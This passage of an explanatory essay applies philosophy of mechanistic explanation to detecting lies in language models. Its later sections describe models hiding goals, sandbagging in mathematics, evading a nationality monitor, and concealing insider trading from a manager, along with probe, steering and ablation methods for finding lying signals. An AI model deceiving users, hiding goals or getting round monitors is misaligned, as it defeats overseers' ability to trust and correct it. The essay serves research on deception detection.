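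Their new test, matched interlevel experiments, splits CR1 into an inhibitory and an excitatory version, rewrites CR2, and also requires the experiments to match.

| Condition | What researchers do to the worm | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Tap the head while preventing the ALML neuron from firing | The worm doesn't back up, or backs up differently |
| CR1e | Stimulate the ALML neuron directly | The worm backs up |
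| CR2* | Tap the head and confirm that the worm backs up | The ALML neuron fires |
| Matching | Compare the neuron's activity across the experiments | The activity is of the same kind, and its values overlap |

If all four conditions hold, the neuron's firing is constitutively relevant to the reflex. CR1i shows that the reflex depends on the firing, CR1e shows that the firing can drive the movement, and CR2* shows that the tap produces the firing in cases where the worm backs up.

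Craver and colleagues added Matching because the other conditions can be met by two different activities. Suppose tapping a worm makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both experiments activate the neuron, but tapping never produces that steady firing, so the experimenter hasn't learned what the bursts do.

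The mismatch can also be one of degree. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of that neuron can poison and kill it. Brushing the head still can't kill the neuron this way, because the hair never raises its firing rate near the lethal range. Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague, since they have no general account of how much overlap is enough or of when two activities are of the same kind.

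They think the test works because constitutive relevance is causal betweenness. A component is causally between the input and the output when the input helps produce the component's activity and that activity helps produce the output.

### What a failed test leaves open

Craver and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, because some genuine components fail them. Humans have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration does not change unless the body is under unusual strain. The removed kidney therefore fails CR1i, even though it had been helping to regulate the concentration.

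A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals, fails for a different reason. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, so the bracket passes CR1i. But it fails CR1e because stimulating it can't drive the bicycle forward, and it fails CR2* because it doesn't change when the rider pedals. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism depends on stable structures like this. For these and for redundant parts, they recommend other evidence, such as the order of events or how the parts are connected.

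Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that this concession gives up the main purpose of the original test. Craver wanted to tell good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, and a good one includes all the components and nothing else. A test that is only sufficient can't show that an explanation includes something irrelevant. For example, the 2007 book excluded increased blood flow because people can perform the task without it. By the same reasoning, a single kidney would be irrelevant, since the body can manage without it. Researchers still need a way to tell a redundant component from a correlate, which the four conditions don't provide.

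The asymmetry matters in debates where one side wants to count more things as parts of a mechanism. Some philosophers hold that devices outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking, and one of them has used the 2021 test to argue that a wearable holographic display is part of the mechanism by which its user predicts protein structure. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test favours this side, because it could confirm that the display is a component but no result could have shown that it isn't.

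This criticism is fair, but it applies only to using the test to exclude parts. If passing the test is sufficient to show that a part belongs, a researcher can still use it to confirm that a particular neuron belongs to a reflex, without a rule for excluding others.

### A part that passes every condition and carries nothing

Baumgartner and Casini argue that passing the test isn't sufficient either, at least on one natural reading of "causally between". The weakest reading requires only a causal path, meaning that the input affects the part in some circumstances and the part affects the output in some circumstances. On that reading the test is too demanding, because CR2* together with either CR1i or CR1e would establish the path without Matching.

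A path in this sense need not carry influence from one end to the other. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it will never make hair grow by this route, even though each link is real. Matching seems designed to exclude such cases, and Craver and colleagues say they have a continuous productive process in mind. Baumgartner and Casini therefore asked whether a part could meet all four conditions when no influence ever runs through it.

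Their example has an input, an output and two parts in between, here called P and Q. All four are either on or off. Background conditions put the system into one of three contexts, A, B or C. With the symbols changed, the equations in their article amount to these rules:

- Q is on exactly when the input is on, in every context.
- P is always on in context A and off in context B. In context C it is on exactly when the input is on.
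- The output is on in context A when P and Q are both on, in context B when P is on, and in context C when Q is on.

An experimenter can also force P on or off, overriding the rule for P. The table shows the result for every case the conditions require.

| | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input off | P on, output off | P off, output off | P off, output off |
| Input on | P on, output on | P off, output off | P on, output on |
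| Input on, P forced off | Output off | Output off | Output on |
| Input off, P forced on | Output off | Output on | Output off |
| Condition tested here | CR1i | CR1e | CR2* |

Suppose researchers run each experiment in a different context. In context A, they turn the input on and the output turns on. They then force P off and the output turns off, so P passes CR1i. In context B, they force P on and the output turns on, so P passes CR1e. In context C, they turn the input on and find both P and the output on, so P passes CR2*. Matching also holds, because P takes the same two values throughout.

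Yet the input never affects the output through P. In contexts A and B, the output depends on P, but the input has no effect on P. This makes P similar to the bicycle's bracket in context A. In context C, the input controls P, but the output depends only on Q, so P resembles blood flow, which follows the task without contributing to it. The researchers made P look like a component by pooling results from different contexts, although P never plays both roles in the same context.

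A standard test from the study of causation avoids the mistake. Researchers stay in one context, hold Q fixed, and switch the input on and off. If the output changes, the influence must have gone through P. In this system, the output doesn't change in any of the three contexts. When they hold P off instead, the input can still change the output through Q in context C. So Q is a component on the process reading, and P is not.

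The example is artificial, and the problem looks easy to fix, since P would have failed if the researchers had run all the experiments in a single context. Forcing P on has no effect in contexts A and C when the input is off, and in context B the input doesn't produce the output at all. As Craver and colleagues restate it, the 2007 test limited both of its conditions to the circumstances relevant to the request for explanation, but the 2021 conditions have no such limit. Restoring it would help, but researchers would first have to know which background conditions to hold constant. Baumgartner and Casini note that the standard test is similarly demanding, because its users must already know the paths between the input and the output and be able to intervene on one without disturbing the others.

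The bracket is a problem for causal betweenness. Pedalling has no effect on it, so it can't lie causally between the pedalling and the movement, even though Craver and colleagues call it a component. They could widen the definition to include standing conditions that affect how the process runs, but then gravity, temperature and the friction of the road would become components of cycling. Including only standing conditions inside the bicycle would exclude gravity, but it would bring back the reference to the whole object that the 2021 version had removed to avoid the original objection.

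### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory starts from the impossibility that they found in the 2007 test. If no one can change a whole without changing its parts, they reason, then this inseparability is what marks out a component. They call the theory No De-Coupling. It says that an activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if the activity belongs to some set of activities that meets four conditions:

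- Parthood: whenever the activities in the set occur, they are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Coupling: among the variables under study, every cause of the phenomenon is also a cause of at least one activity in the set.
- Minimality: Coupling would fail if anyone removed any activity from the set.
- No De-Coupling: Coupling continues to hold however many further variables researchers add to the study.

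Minimality excludes redundant parts from a mechanism. In the car example, whatever changes the car's movement also changes something in the set of engine, transmission, wheels and air conditioning. This is still true if the set leaves out the air conditioning, so the air conditioning is redundant. The ashtray is redundant for the same reason. An accident may bend the ashtray and stop the car, but such an accident also damages the engine or another part that the movement depends on.

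No De-Coupling separates real components from parts that have merely changed together with the phenomenon so far. To apply it to *Mimosa*, botanists would look for a cause that folds the leaves without affecting the potassium release, the pressure in the cells or the collapse of the tissue. They might try heat, electric current, darkness and various drugs. Finding one such cause would show that these three activities don't form a set of the required kind. After many failed attempts, they could infer that the activities constitute the folding.

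However, experimenters could never finish checking this condition, because it covers all possible causes of the phenomenon and they can test only some of them. In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini concluded that no experiment could decisively establish constitution, even in an ideal laboratory, because the data always fit a purely causal model too. Researchers should prefer the model with components because it explains why every attempt to separate the whole from its parts has failed, whereas under the causal model those failures are a coincidence. Ruling a part out is no easier, because an activity that drops out of one set might belong to another. Researchers can conclude that a part is irrelevant only after a long search has failed to find a set that includes it.

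Compared with the 2021 test, the theory can support verdicts both for and against a part being a component, but these verdicts are provisional and require many more experiments. It handles the kidneys better, since both count as components, although possibly as members of different sets. Under the theory, a standing condition like the bracket isn't a component of the bicycle's movement. Baumgartner and Casini reason that the bracket and the movement are statistically independent, which is hard to reconcile with their remark earlier in the same article that the bracket influences the movement.

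Piccinini doubts that the theory makes sense at all. When a person pushes a cart full of groceries, the push moves the groceries because they are in the cart. On Piccinini's view, the push doesn't have separate causal paths to the cart and the groceries, so it isn't a common cause of the kind that Coupling requires. Krickel replied below the post that Woodward's theory is about variables, and that the cart's motion and the groceries' motion are different variables, so the paths to them are different too. This reply defends the theory as causal modelling, but it makes the number of paths depend partly on how the researcher chooses to describe the world.

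### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Even if researchers could identify every component, it would still be unclear how much of what they know belongs in an explanation. Critics have accused philosophers of mechanism of believing that every added detail makes an explanation better, which would count against the simplified models scientists use everywhere. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this. An ideally complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use, and scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out.

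Craver and David Kaplan gave a more exact answer in 2020. According to Kohar's conference slides, *mechanistic explanatory texts*, they hold that adding details improves an explanation only if the details are relevant. They call an explanation of why P happened rather than P′ "Salmon-complete", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, if it covers all the factors constitutively relevant to that contrast and no others.

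Which parts belong in an explanation depends on the contrast in the question. If someone asks why a bicycle is moving rather than standing still, the answer includes the rotation of the spindle and the pull of the chain. If they ask why it is moving at 20 kilometres an hour rather than 15 with the rider pedalling at the same rate, the answer is the choice of gear. The chain pulls in both cases, so the fact that it pulls doesn't explain the difference. The exact alloy of the frame may be irrelevant to both questions.

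Philosophers disagree about whether a mechanistic explanation can leave out relevant detail. Kohar quotes Arnon Levy's complaint that the mechanistic outlook has no place for models that are sketchy on purpose. Levy's example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which Craver regards as an incomplete sketch. Boone and Piccinini reply in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction. An explanation of a general phenomenon has to pick out the components and relations that produce it in general, so it omits features peculiar to individual cases.

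Craver and Kaplan's standard also depends on the unresolved dispute about tests. Researchers could make sure an explanation contains only relevant factors by running matched interlevel experiments on each one, in a single context, and keeping those that pass. But to know that it contains every relevant factor, they would have to show that everything they left out is irrelevant. A failed experiment doesn't show that, so the explanation could still be missing a relevant part, such as a second kidney.

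## What a mechanism of lying would have to explain

The worm's reflex is easy to specify as backward movement in response to a tap on the head. Lying is harder to specify because the same false sentence can come from several different behaviours, and part of the mechanism behind one may play no role in another.

### Errors, knowing falsehoods and strategic deception

Suppose a shop closes at five, but its chatbot tells a customer that it closes at six. The model may simply be wrong because it learned outdated hours. It may have looked up the right hours and said "six" anyway because its instructions require that answer. Or it may have said "six" to raise online sales, since customers who find the door locked tend to order online.

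| Behaviour | What it requires | What a mechanism would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| False output | The statement is false | Why the model said something false rather than something true |
| Knowing falsehood | The model takes the statement to be false | Why the statement departs from what the model takes to be true |
| Strategic deception | The model tries to cause a false belief because this serves a goal | Why the statement depends on the goal and on what the listener knows |

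An error may involve only bad recall, so its mechanism need not contain anything a lie detector should respond to. A knowing falsehood requires a state that carries the correct closing time and a process that prevents this state from determining the answer. In strategic deception, the answer must also depend on the customer. If the customer is standing in front of a sign showing the right hours, saying "six" won't raise sales, so a strategic deceiver has no reason to say it.

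Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as making a false statement that one doesn't believe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can deceive without lying, as an athlete does with a feint, and can say false things without lying, as in jokes, fiction and role-play. Both definitions assume that the speaker has beliefs, and the definition of deception also assumes intentions. Whether language models have either is controversial. A weaker definition could count a model as deceptive whenever its answers reliably mislead users, but then there would be no reason to look inside the model, because only its answers and their effects would matter.

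Hollinsworth and colleagues keep the requirement about belief but not the one about intention. By their definition, a transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's last response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given the text that came before. The statement may be true. If a model believes the shop closes at five but says "six", that is a knowing falsehood even if the shop extended its hours this morning and six is the right answer.

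Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus instead on strategic deception, which they define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They think developers can deal with non-strategic misleading behaviour in other ways. Flattery, for example, shows up in ordinary tests, and developers can train against it. A strategic deceiver might behave well in those tests to pass them.

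They also suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could catch strategic deception, since a deceiver must be able to say what it knows to be false. But a model can also deceive by leaving things out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes strategic omission in its taxonomy, as when a negotiating model conceals its true preferences to get a better deal. Smith and colleagues' idea of questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers would help, because a direct question forces a model that has left something out to admit it, refuse to answer or say something false.

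### Grounds for ascribing a belief

Researchers still need some way to decide what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement s in a context C:

- Evidence in the context: C contains clear evidence for s, such as the result of a search the model ran.
- Neutral questioning: C contains some pressure that should lead a model with this training to deny s, and the model asserts s with high probability once researchers make the smallest change that removes the pressure. The changed context must not contain a competing incentive.
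- Training: the model does well on a body of training text, and could not do so without internalising that s is true.

They call a falsehood contextual when the evidence against it is in the context, so the transcript alone shows that it is false. They call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, including the Bird Labs model's denial of its goal.

Each of these grounds can fail. A model may overlook a line in a long document, so evidence in the context isn't always evidence the model has taken in. Neutral questioning assumes that adding pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the questions it answered the same way every time, and then added a hint from an answer key pointing to a different answer. But an answer key is also evidence, and a student who saw one might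 sincerely change their mind. One follow-up question avoids this problem by asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If the model switched to the key's answer, saying yes is false whether or not the key changed its mind.

A model trained to behave in a certain way might not learn that it behaves that way, so its denials might not be lies. One of the model organisms in the study had learned to hide a goal of underperforming in mathematics, but Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that it may not believe it has this goal when simply asked. Part of their evidence is that their probe flagged its denials much more reliably once the context contained an example of the behaviour. This reasoning relies on the probe to judge whether the denials were correctly labelled as lies, although those labels were meant to test the probe.

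The Bird Labs model raises a related difficulty. Its training gave it the goal only for enterprise customers and kept its behaviour close to the original model's for free-tier customers. When a free-tier customer asks about the goal, the model denies having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model then takes on a free-tier persona that "believes" there is no such goal. If so, the denial is honest, although the same weights would produce a lie for an enterprise customer.

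Von Klinski and colleagues use one persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, as the standard for what a model believes, rather than treating belief as relative to each persona. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as that assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They establish this belief by sampling five answers to each question. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users receive the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Under the usual philosophical definition, which excludes role-play, the same sentence isn't a lie. Two monitors, each built to a different one of these definitions, could therefore disagree about the sentence without either malfunctioning.

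### Reflexes, role-play and changes of belief

Smith and colleagues think the lack of clearly labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They describe three reasons why researchers struggle to label examples.

A reflex can look like a strategy. An opossum fools predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice resembles the opossum, since it seems unlikely to be trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

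It often isn't obvious whether a model is planning to deceive. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher wording for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the task is so narrow, but say that settling the question would take further investigation. A habit needs only a link from nationality to wording, while a plan also needs some internal state that represents what the monitor will notice.

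Role-play is another source of doubt. MASK, a widely used test of honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that everything was fine, but also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took the President to be real. When they asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, all except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. However, the question itself may have led the models to doubt the prompts, so their answers are weak evidence of what they assumed during the role-play.

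An apparent lie can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. It may have been trying to refuse while still answering with one letter. Smith and colleagues also allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

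Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then struggled to get it to say otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

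These problems remain if the target is statements the model knows are false instead of strategic deception, as Hollinsworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Asking the model will often fail to show which is the case, because a model that keeps up a lie will also lie about whether it is lying.

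### From a misleading output to its cause

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips two coins. One decides whether the system will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. If the coins were biased so that each of these outcomes came up 90% of the time, the share would rise to 81%. But neither coin depends on the other or on anything about the user, so nothing in the system selects the false report because it misleads. A researcher who counted only outcomes would conclude that the system often deceives, even though it has no mechanism for deception.

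Shkolnikov describes four mistakes of this kind and tests each on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the experiments on trading, the measure is how strongly a model prefers the deceptive answer D to the truthful answer T before it gives either:

preference = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

If a model gives D a probability of 0.3 and T a probability of 0.6, its preference for deceiving is 1/3.

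Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. In the experiment, each model saw ten options and had to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so every run was in the same state, and no particular option could have been the chosen one. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. When the prompt instead told the model that its secret choice was number 8, it assigned about 99.9% of the probability to 8. The models can therefore retain a secret choice they have been given, but their answer to a later question doesn't show that they had made a choice before it was asked. The same caution applies to monitors that append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?". These monitors read a state that the question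 helped create, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model meant to mislead when it first answered.

Selection misattribution is the mistake of assuming that a model's output is the answer it rated most likely. Models usually sample their words, so they sometimes produce an answer they rated less likely. Shkolnikov asked Gemma and Qwen to count entries in an equipment log. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. Shkolnikov also had a random selector outside the model choose the answer. It chose the false one about 53% of the time, even though the models rated the true answer more likely in most cases.

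Even a real preference for a false answer may have nothing to do with misleading anyone, and Shkolnikov calls the failure to check this utility misattribution. The stock-trading scenario comes from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn's 2023 study of a simulated trading agent called Alpha, which receives an inside tip and later reports to its manager, Amy. It allows a simple comparison:

| | Model prefers to admit a trade | Model prefers to deny a trade |
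|---|---|---|
| It traded | Truthful | False, and protects its gains |
| It did not trade | False, and gains nothing | Truthful |

A model that simply tends to get things wrong should prefer both false answers about equally. If it prefers the false answer mainly when it has gains to protect, the benefit of misleading Amy is probably part of the reason.

Shkolnikov's clearest result came from a version of the sceptical dog owner experiment that varied what Amy already knew. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy had not already heard about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These averages depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the honest answer was "yes", as when the question was whether inside information had reached Alpha, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When the honest answer was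 "no", it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. A mechanism that tracked whether Amy could be misled should work for both kinds of question, so the result supports some sensitivity to the listener but not a general strategy. A follow-up tested whether the models were responding to the report's likely effect on Amy's beliefs, but it was inconclusive.

The role of the goal is even less clear. In Gemma, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it would forfeit them. If the model were pursuing the stated goal, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on check questions about what concealment would forfeit.

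Emergence misattribution is the mistake of concluding that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself when its prompt or training may have supplied it. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and in another condition also told them how to hide it. Telling them how increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. This doesn't show that the models can't devise a strategy themselves, and Shkolnikov did not preregister the experiment.

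In the terms used earlier for memory, how lying works is a constitutive question, while where a strategy came from is an etiological one. Someone who reads out another person's misleading script can still know that it is false. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. An honesty monitor therefore doesn't need to establish that a model invented its lie, though this would matter a great deal to someone asking whether the model has its own goals.

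### Describing an agent and describing an algorithm

Even if researchers solved all these labelling problems, they would still have to find the labelled behaviour in the network, and Smith and colleagues argue that it may not correspond to anything there. Calling a system deceptive means taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which is to predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Interpretability describes the same system as an algorithm, for example by showing that a direction in one layer makes a certain word more likely, and terms in one description may have no counterpart in the other.

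In the simplest case, a single variable inside the model would control whether it lies. Researchers have found something close to this for refusal, where a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model declines a request. If lying had such a variable, and the model could not lie without it, a probe that measured it would detect any lie.

Deception might instead consist of several simpler states, such as what the model takes to be true, what it asserts and what it expects the listener to believe. A probe for each might work while a single linear probe for lying failed. Let t be 1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false, and let a be 1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. The model lies when t and a differ. A linear probe that could read only these two states would compute

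score = w₁t + w₂a + b

The two kinds of lie, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have an average score of b, as do the two kinds of honest answer, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No threshold can therefore put both lies on one side and both honest answers on the other. Monitoring would still be possible, because an auditor could read t and a separately and compare them, or the model might itself compute whether they differ.

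The network could also contain redundant copies of a state and use different ones depending on a question's wording. A probe trained on one copy would then miss lies that depend on another. More varied training data would help if its lies covered all the copies.

The hardest possibility is that deception may have no separate counterpart in the model. In an example from Gilbert Ryle, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these are organised, not another building. Dennett gives the example of a chess programmer who remarks that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicts how the program plays, but the program contains no explicit statement of such a policy.

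*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains how this could happen. The program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move rates as aggressive enough. Since few opening moves are aggressive, it would often reach the queen too early. Or its weak tactics might allow good opponents to draw the queen out, so that the policy comes partly from how the opponents play. Even if the program contained a rule to move the queen early, Cummins would not call this a belief. The program would execute the rule as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and could not reason from it or revise it on evidence. Smith and colleagues' standard is more lenient, since ascribing the belief does predict how the program plays.

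A probe could sometimes work even without an explicit representation to detect. In Cummins's first case, a probe could learn to recognise the state the program is in when it starts to consider queen moves. In the second case, a probe could learn which states usually come before an early queen move, but the association might disappear against opponents who play differently. Likewise, a language model's answer could mislead one audience and not another because they assume different things, even though nothing inside the model differs.

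Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a table that stores a reply to every possible input. Some replies might look like strategic deception, but a probe trained on some entries would not generalize to the rest. Such a table is physically impossible, since even one for GPT-3 would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more realistic case is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a separate search. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the same problem, its author contrasts such a search with a program that ranks moves by an explicit rule, and leaves open which of the two a neural network resembles.

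Critics reply that researchers can make progress without a general theory connecting agents to algorithms. The refusal direction was useful without one, and even learning that a state depends on one half of a network would narrow the search. This seems right for an auditor with what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, who can use a probe that catches only some lies. But it doesn't help much with the strong hope, because ruling out a hidden goal requires a reason to think that the relevant lies are among those with a readable counterpart. Success with refusal, or with simple lies told on instruction, doesn't provide that reason.

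## Applying the tests to signals of lying in language models

Craver and colleagues wrote their four conditions with worms in mind, but a language model is in some ways easier to study. A biologist can stimulate a neuron only roughly, and no worm is in quite the same state twice. Researchers who have a model's weights can set any activation to any value and repeat a run exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it strange that people can know every number in a network and still not know how it performs a task.

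### The four conditions as experiments on a model

Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. They ablate a signal by setting the output of part of the model to zero, or by subtracting the activations' component along a chosen direction. They steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes. They patch by running the model on two texts and copying selected activations from one run into the other, for example from the run on an honest answer into the run on a lie.

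For lying, the input is pressure to say something false, and the output is a knowing falsehood.

| Condition | In the worm | In a language model | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR2* | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Put the model under pressure to lie, confirm that it lies, and read the signal | The signal differs from its value in honest answers |
| CR1i | Tap the head while silencing the neuron | Apply the same pressure and ablate the signal | The lie stops or changes |
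| CR1e | Stimulate the neuron without a tap | Remove the pressure and add the signal | The model lies |
| Matching | Compare the neuron's activity across experiments | Compare the values that researchers impose with those in ordinary lies and honest answers | The ranges overlap |

A model that makes a false statement under steering may be lying, but the steering may also have damaged its recall. Researchers should therefore check that the correct answer is still readable somewhere in the model's activations. Ablation raises a similar problem, because it can turn a lie into nonsense or a refusal instead of the truth. All four experiments must also use the same signal and the same kind of prompt, because pooling different contexts made Baumgartner and Casini's part P look like a component.

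Probe results meet only the reading condition, CR2*, and some don't meet even that. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for instance, trained on data that contained no completed lies, although they tested on the model's own deceptive replies. A probe can also be accurate when no later layer uses the signal.

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model does not use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied how models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete rhyming couplets. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But by patching the activations, Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to produce the rhyme.

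### Steering beyond the natural range

Matching is easy to neglect, because steering nearly always has some effect if researchers push hard enough. Suppose a signal s averages 1 in honest answers and 6 in ordinary lies, and never exceeds 8. Let the log-odds of the false answer over the true one be

log-odds = u + 0.5·s

where u is the combined influence of everything else in the model. It is −7 for a plain question and 1 under pressure to lie. Applying σ to the log-odds gives the probability of the false answer.

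| Experiment | Signal s | Log-odds | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no intervention | 1 | −6.5 | 0.2% |
| Plain question, add 5 | 6 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Plain question, add 7 | 8 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Plain question, add 20 | 21 | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| Pressure to lie, no intervention | 6 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Pressure to lie, reset the signal to 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 81.8% |

Within the signal's natural range, steering never makes an honest model give false answers more than 5% of the time. A researcher who added 20 to the signal could report a rate of 97%, but no ordinary lie has a signal anywhere near 21. Moving the signal from its honest average to its lying average changes the log-odds of a false answer by 2.5, while the difference between an ordinary honest answer and an ordinary lie is 10.5. The signal therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference, and something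 else in the model accounts for the rest.

The last row is consistent with this, since resetting the signal leaves most of the lies in place. A fall from 98% to 82% would still satisfy CR1i on a literal reading, so a useful report of such an experiment would include the size of the effect within the natural range, not just whether there was one.

### Truth labels and instructed lies

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran an early version of these experiments in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They showed models a few statements labelled true or false, then an unlabelled one, and measured which label the model assigned higher probability. Adding a truth direction to the activations made models more likely to label false statements true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement to the score of the average true one,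 which partly satisfies Matching. Directions computed as the difference between class means had larger effects than those found by logistic regression. However, no model in these experiments was lying, and the direction concerns what a model represents as true, which is only one part of lying.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lies directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to lie and then asked simple questions, such as the capital of Australia. They tracked the forming answer with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word predictions, skipping the remaining layers. At the question mark, the lens predicted "Canberra" from the late layers. Over the next few tokens, which are formatting markers between the question and the reply, the predictions changed to wrong cities, and the model answered "Melbourne".

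Huan and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. They set the feed-forward outputs at the formatting tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 examples. Doing this in roughly the first 15 layers sharply reduced the model's ability to lie and often made it tell the truth. It had much less effect when the model was answering honestly. By blocking attention between chosen tokens, they also found that information about the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and information from words such as "lie" reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found a similar depth in a lying task, where patching individual parts of the attention layers had its strongest effects in layers 13 to 15.

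Those parts are attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and each bring in different information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Huan and colleagues removed heads one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal reduced lying most. After they removed 12, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie only as often as it made ordinary errors. This is a strong result for CR1i, because the score falls only if the model gives the correct answer again.

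However, the heads may carry the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. If they pass on the word "lie", removing them makes the model behave as if nobody had asked it to lie. They would still be part of the mechanism for instructed lying, but they might do nothing in the Bird Labs model, which lies without any such word in its prompt. Huan and colleagues give an example of the ablation working in a longer reply, but that prompt also asks for untruthful answers.

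They also derived a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts and steered with it in layers 10 to 15. When the model was instructed to lie, steering toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering toward lying lowered it to zero. The second result isn't quite CR1e, since the prompt had already asked for lies. Their check on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is a better guide because nothing in it asks the model to lie. At half strength, steering toward lying lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.1%, and steering toward honesty lowered it to 59.4%. So at that strength the direction produces few lies when the model isn't under pressure to lie, and some of the lost accuracy may come from steering harming the model's performance in general.

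Of the studies of lying, Huan and colleagues' is the most informative on Matching. They plotted the activations of true answers, errors, lies and steered answers along the two directions of greatest variation. By the end of the steered layers, the steered answers lay between the lies and the true answers, and later layers moved them closer to the true ones. This suggests that steering pushed the activations by an ordinary amount, although a plot of two directions out of 4,096 can miss a lot.

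### Deception without an instruction

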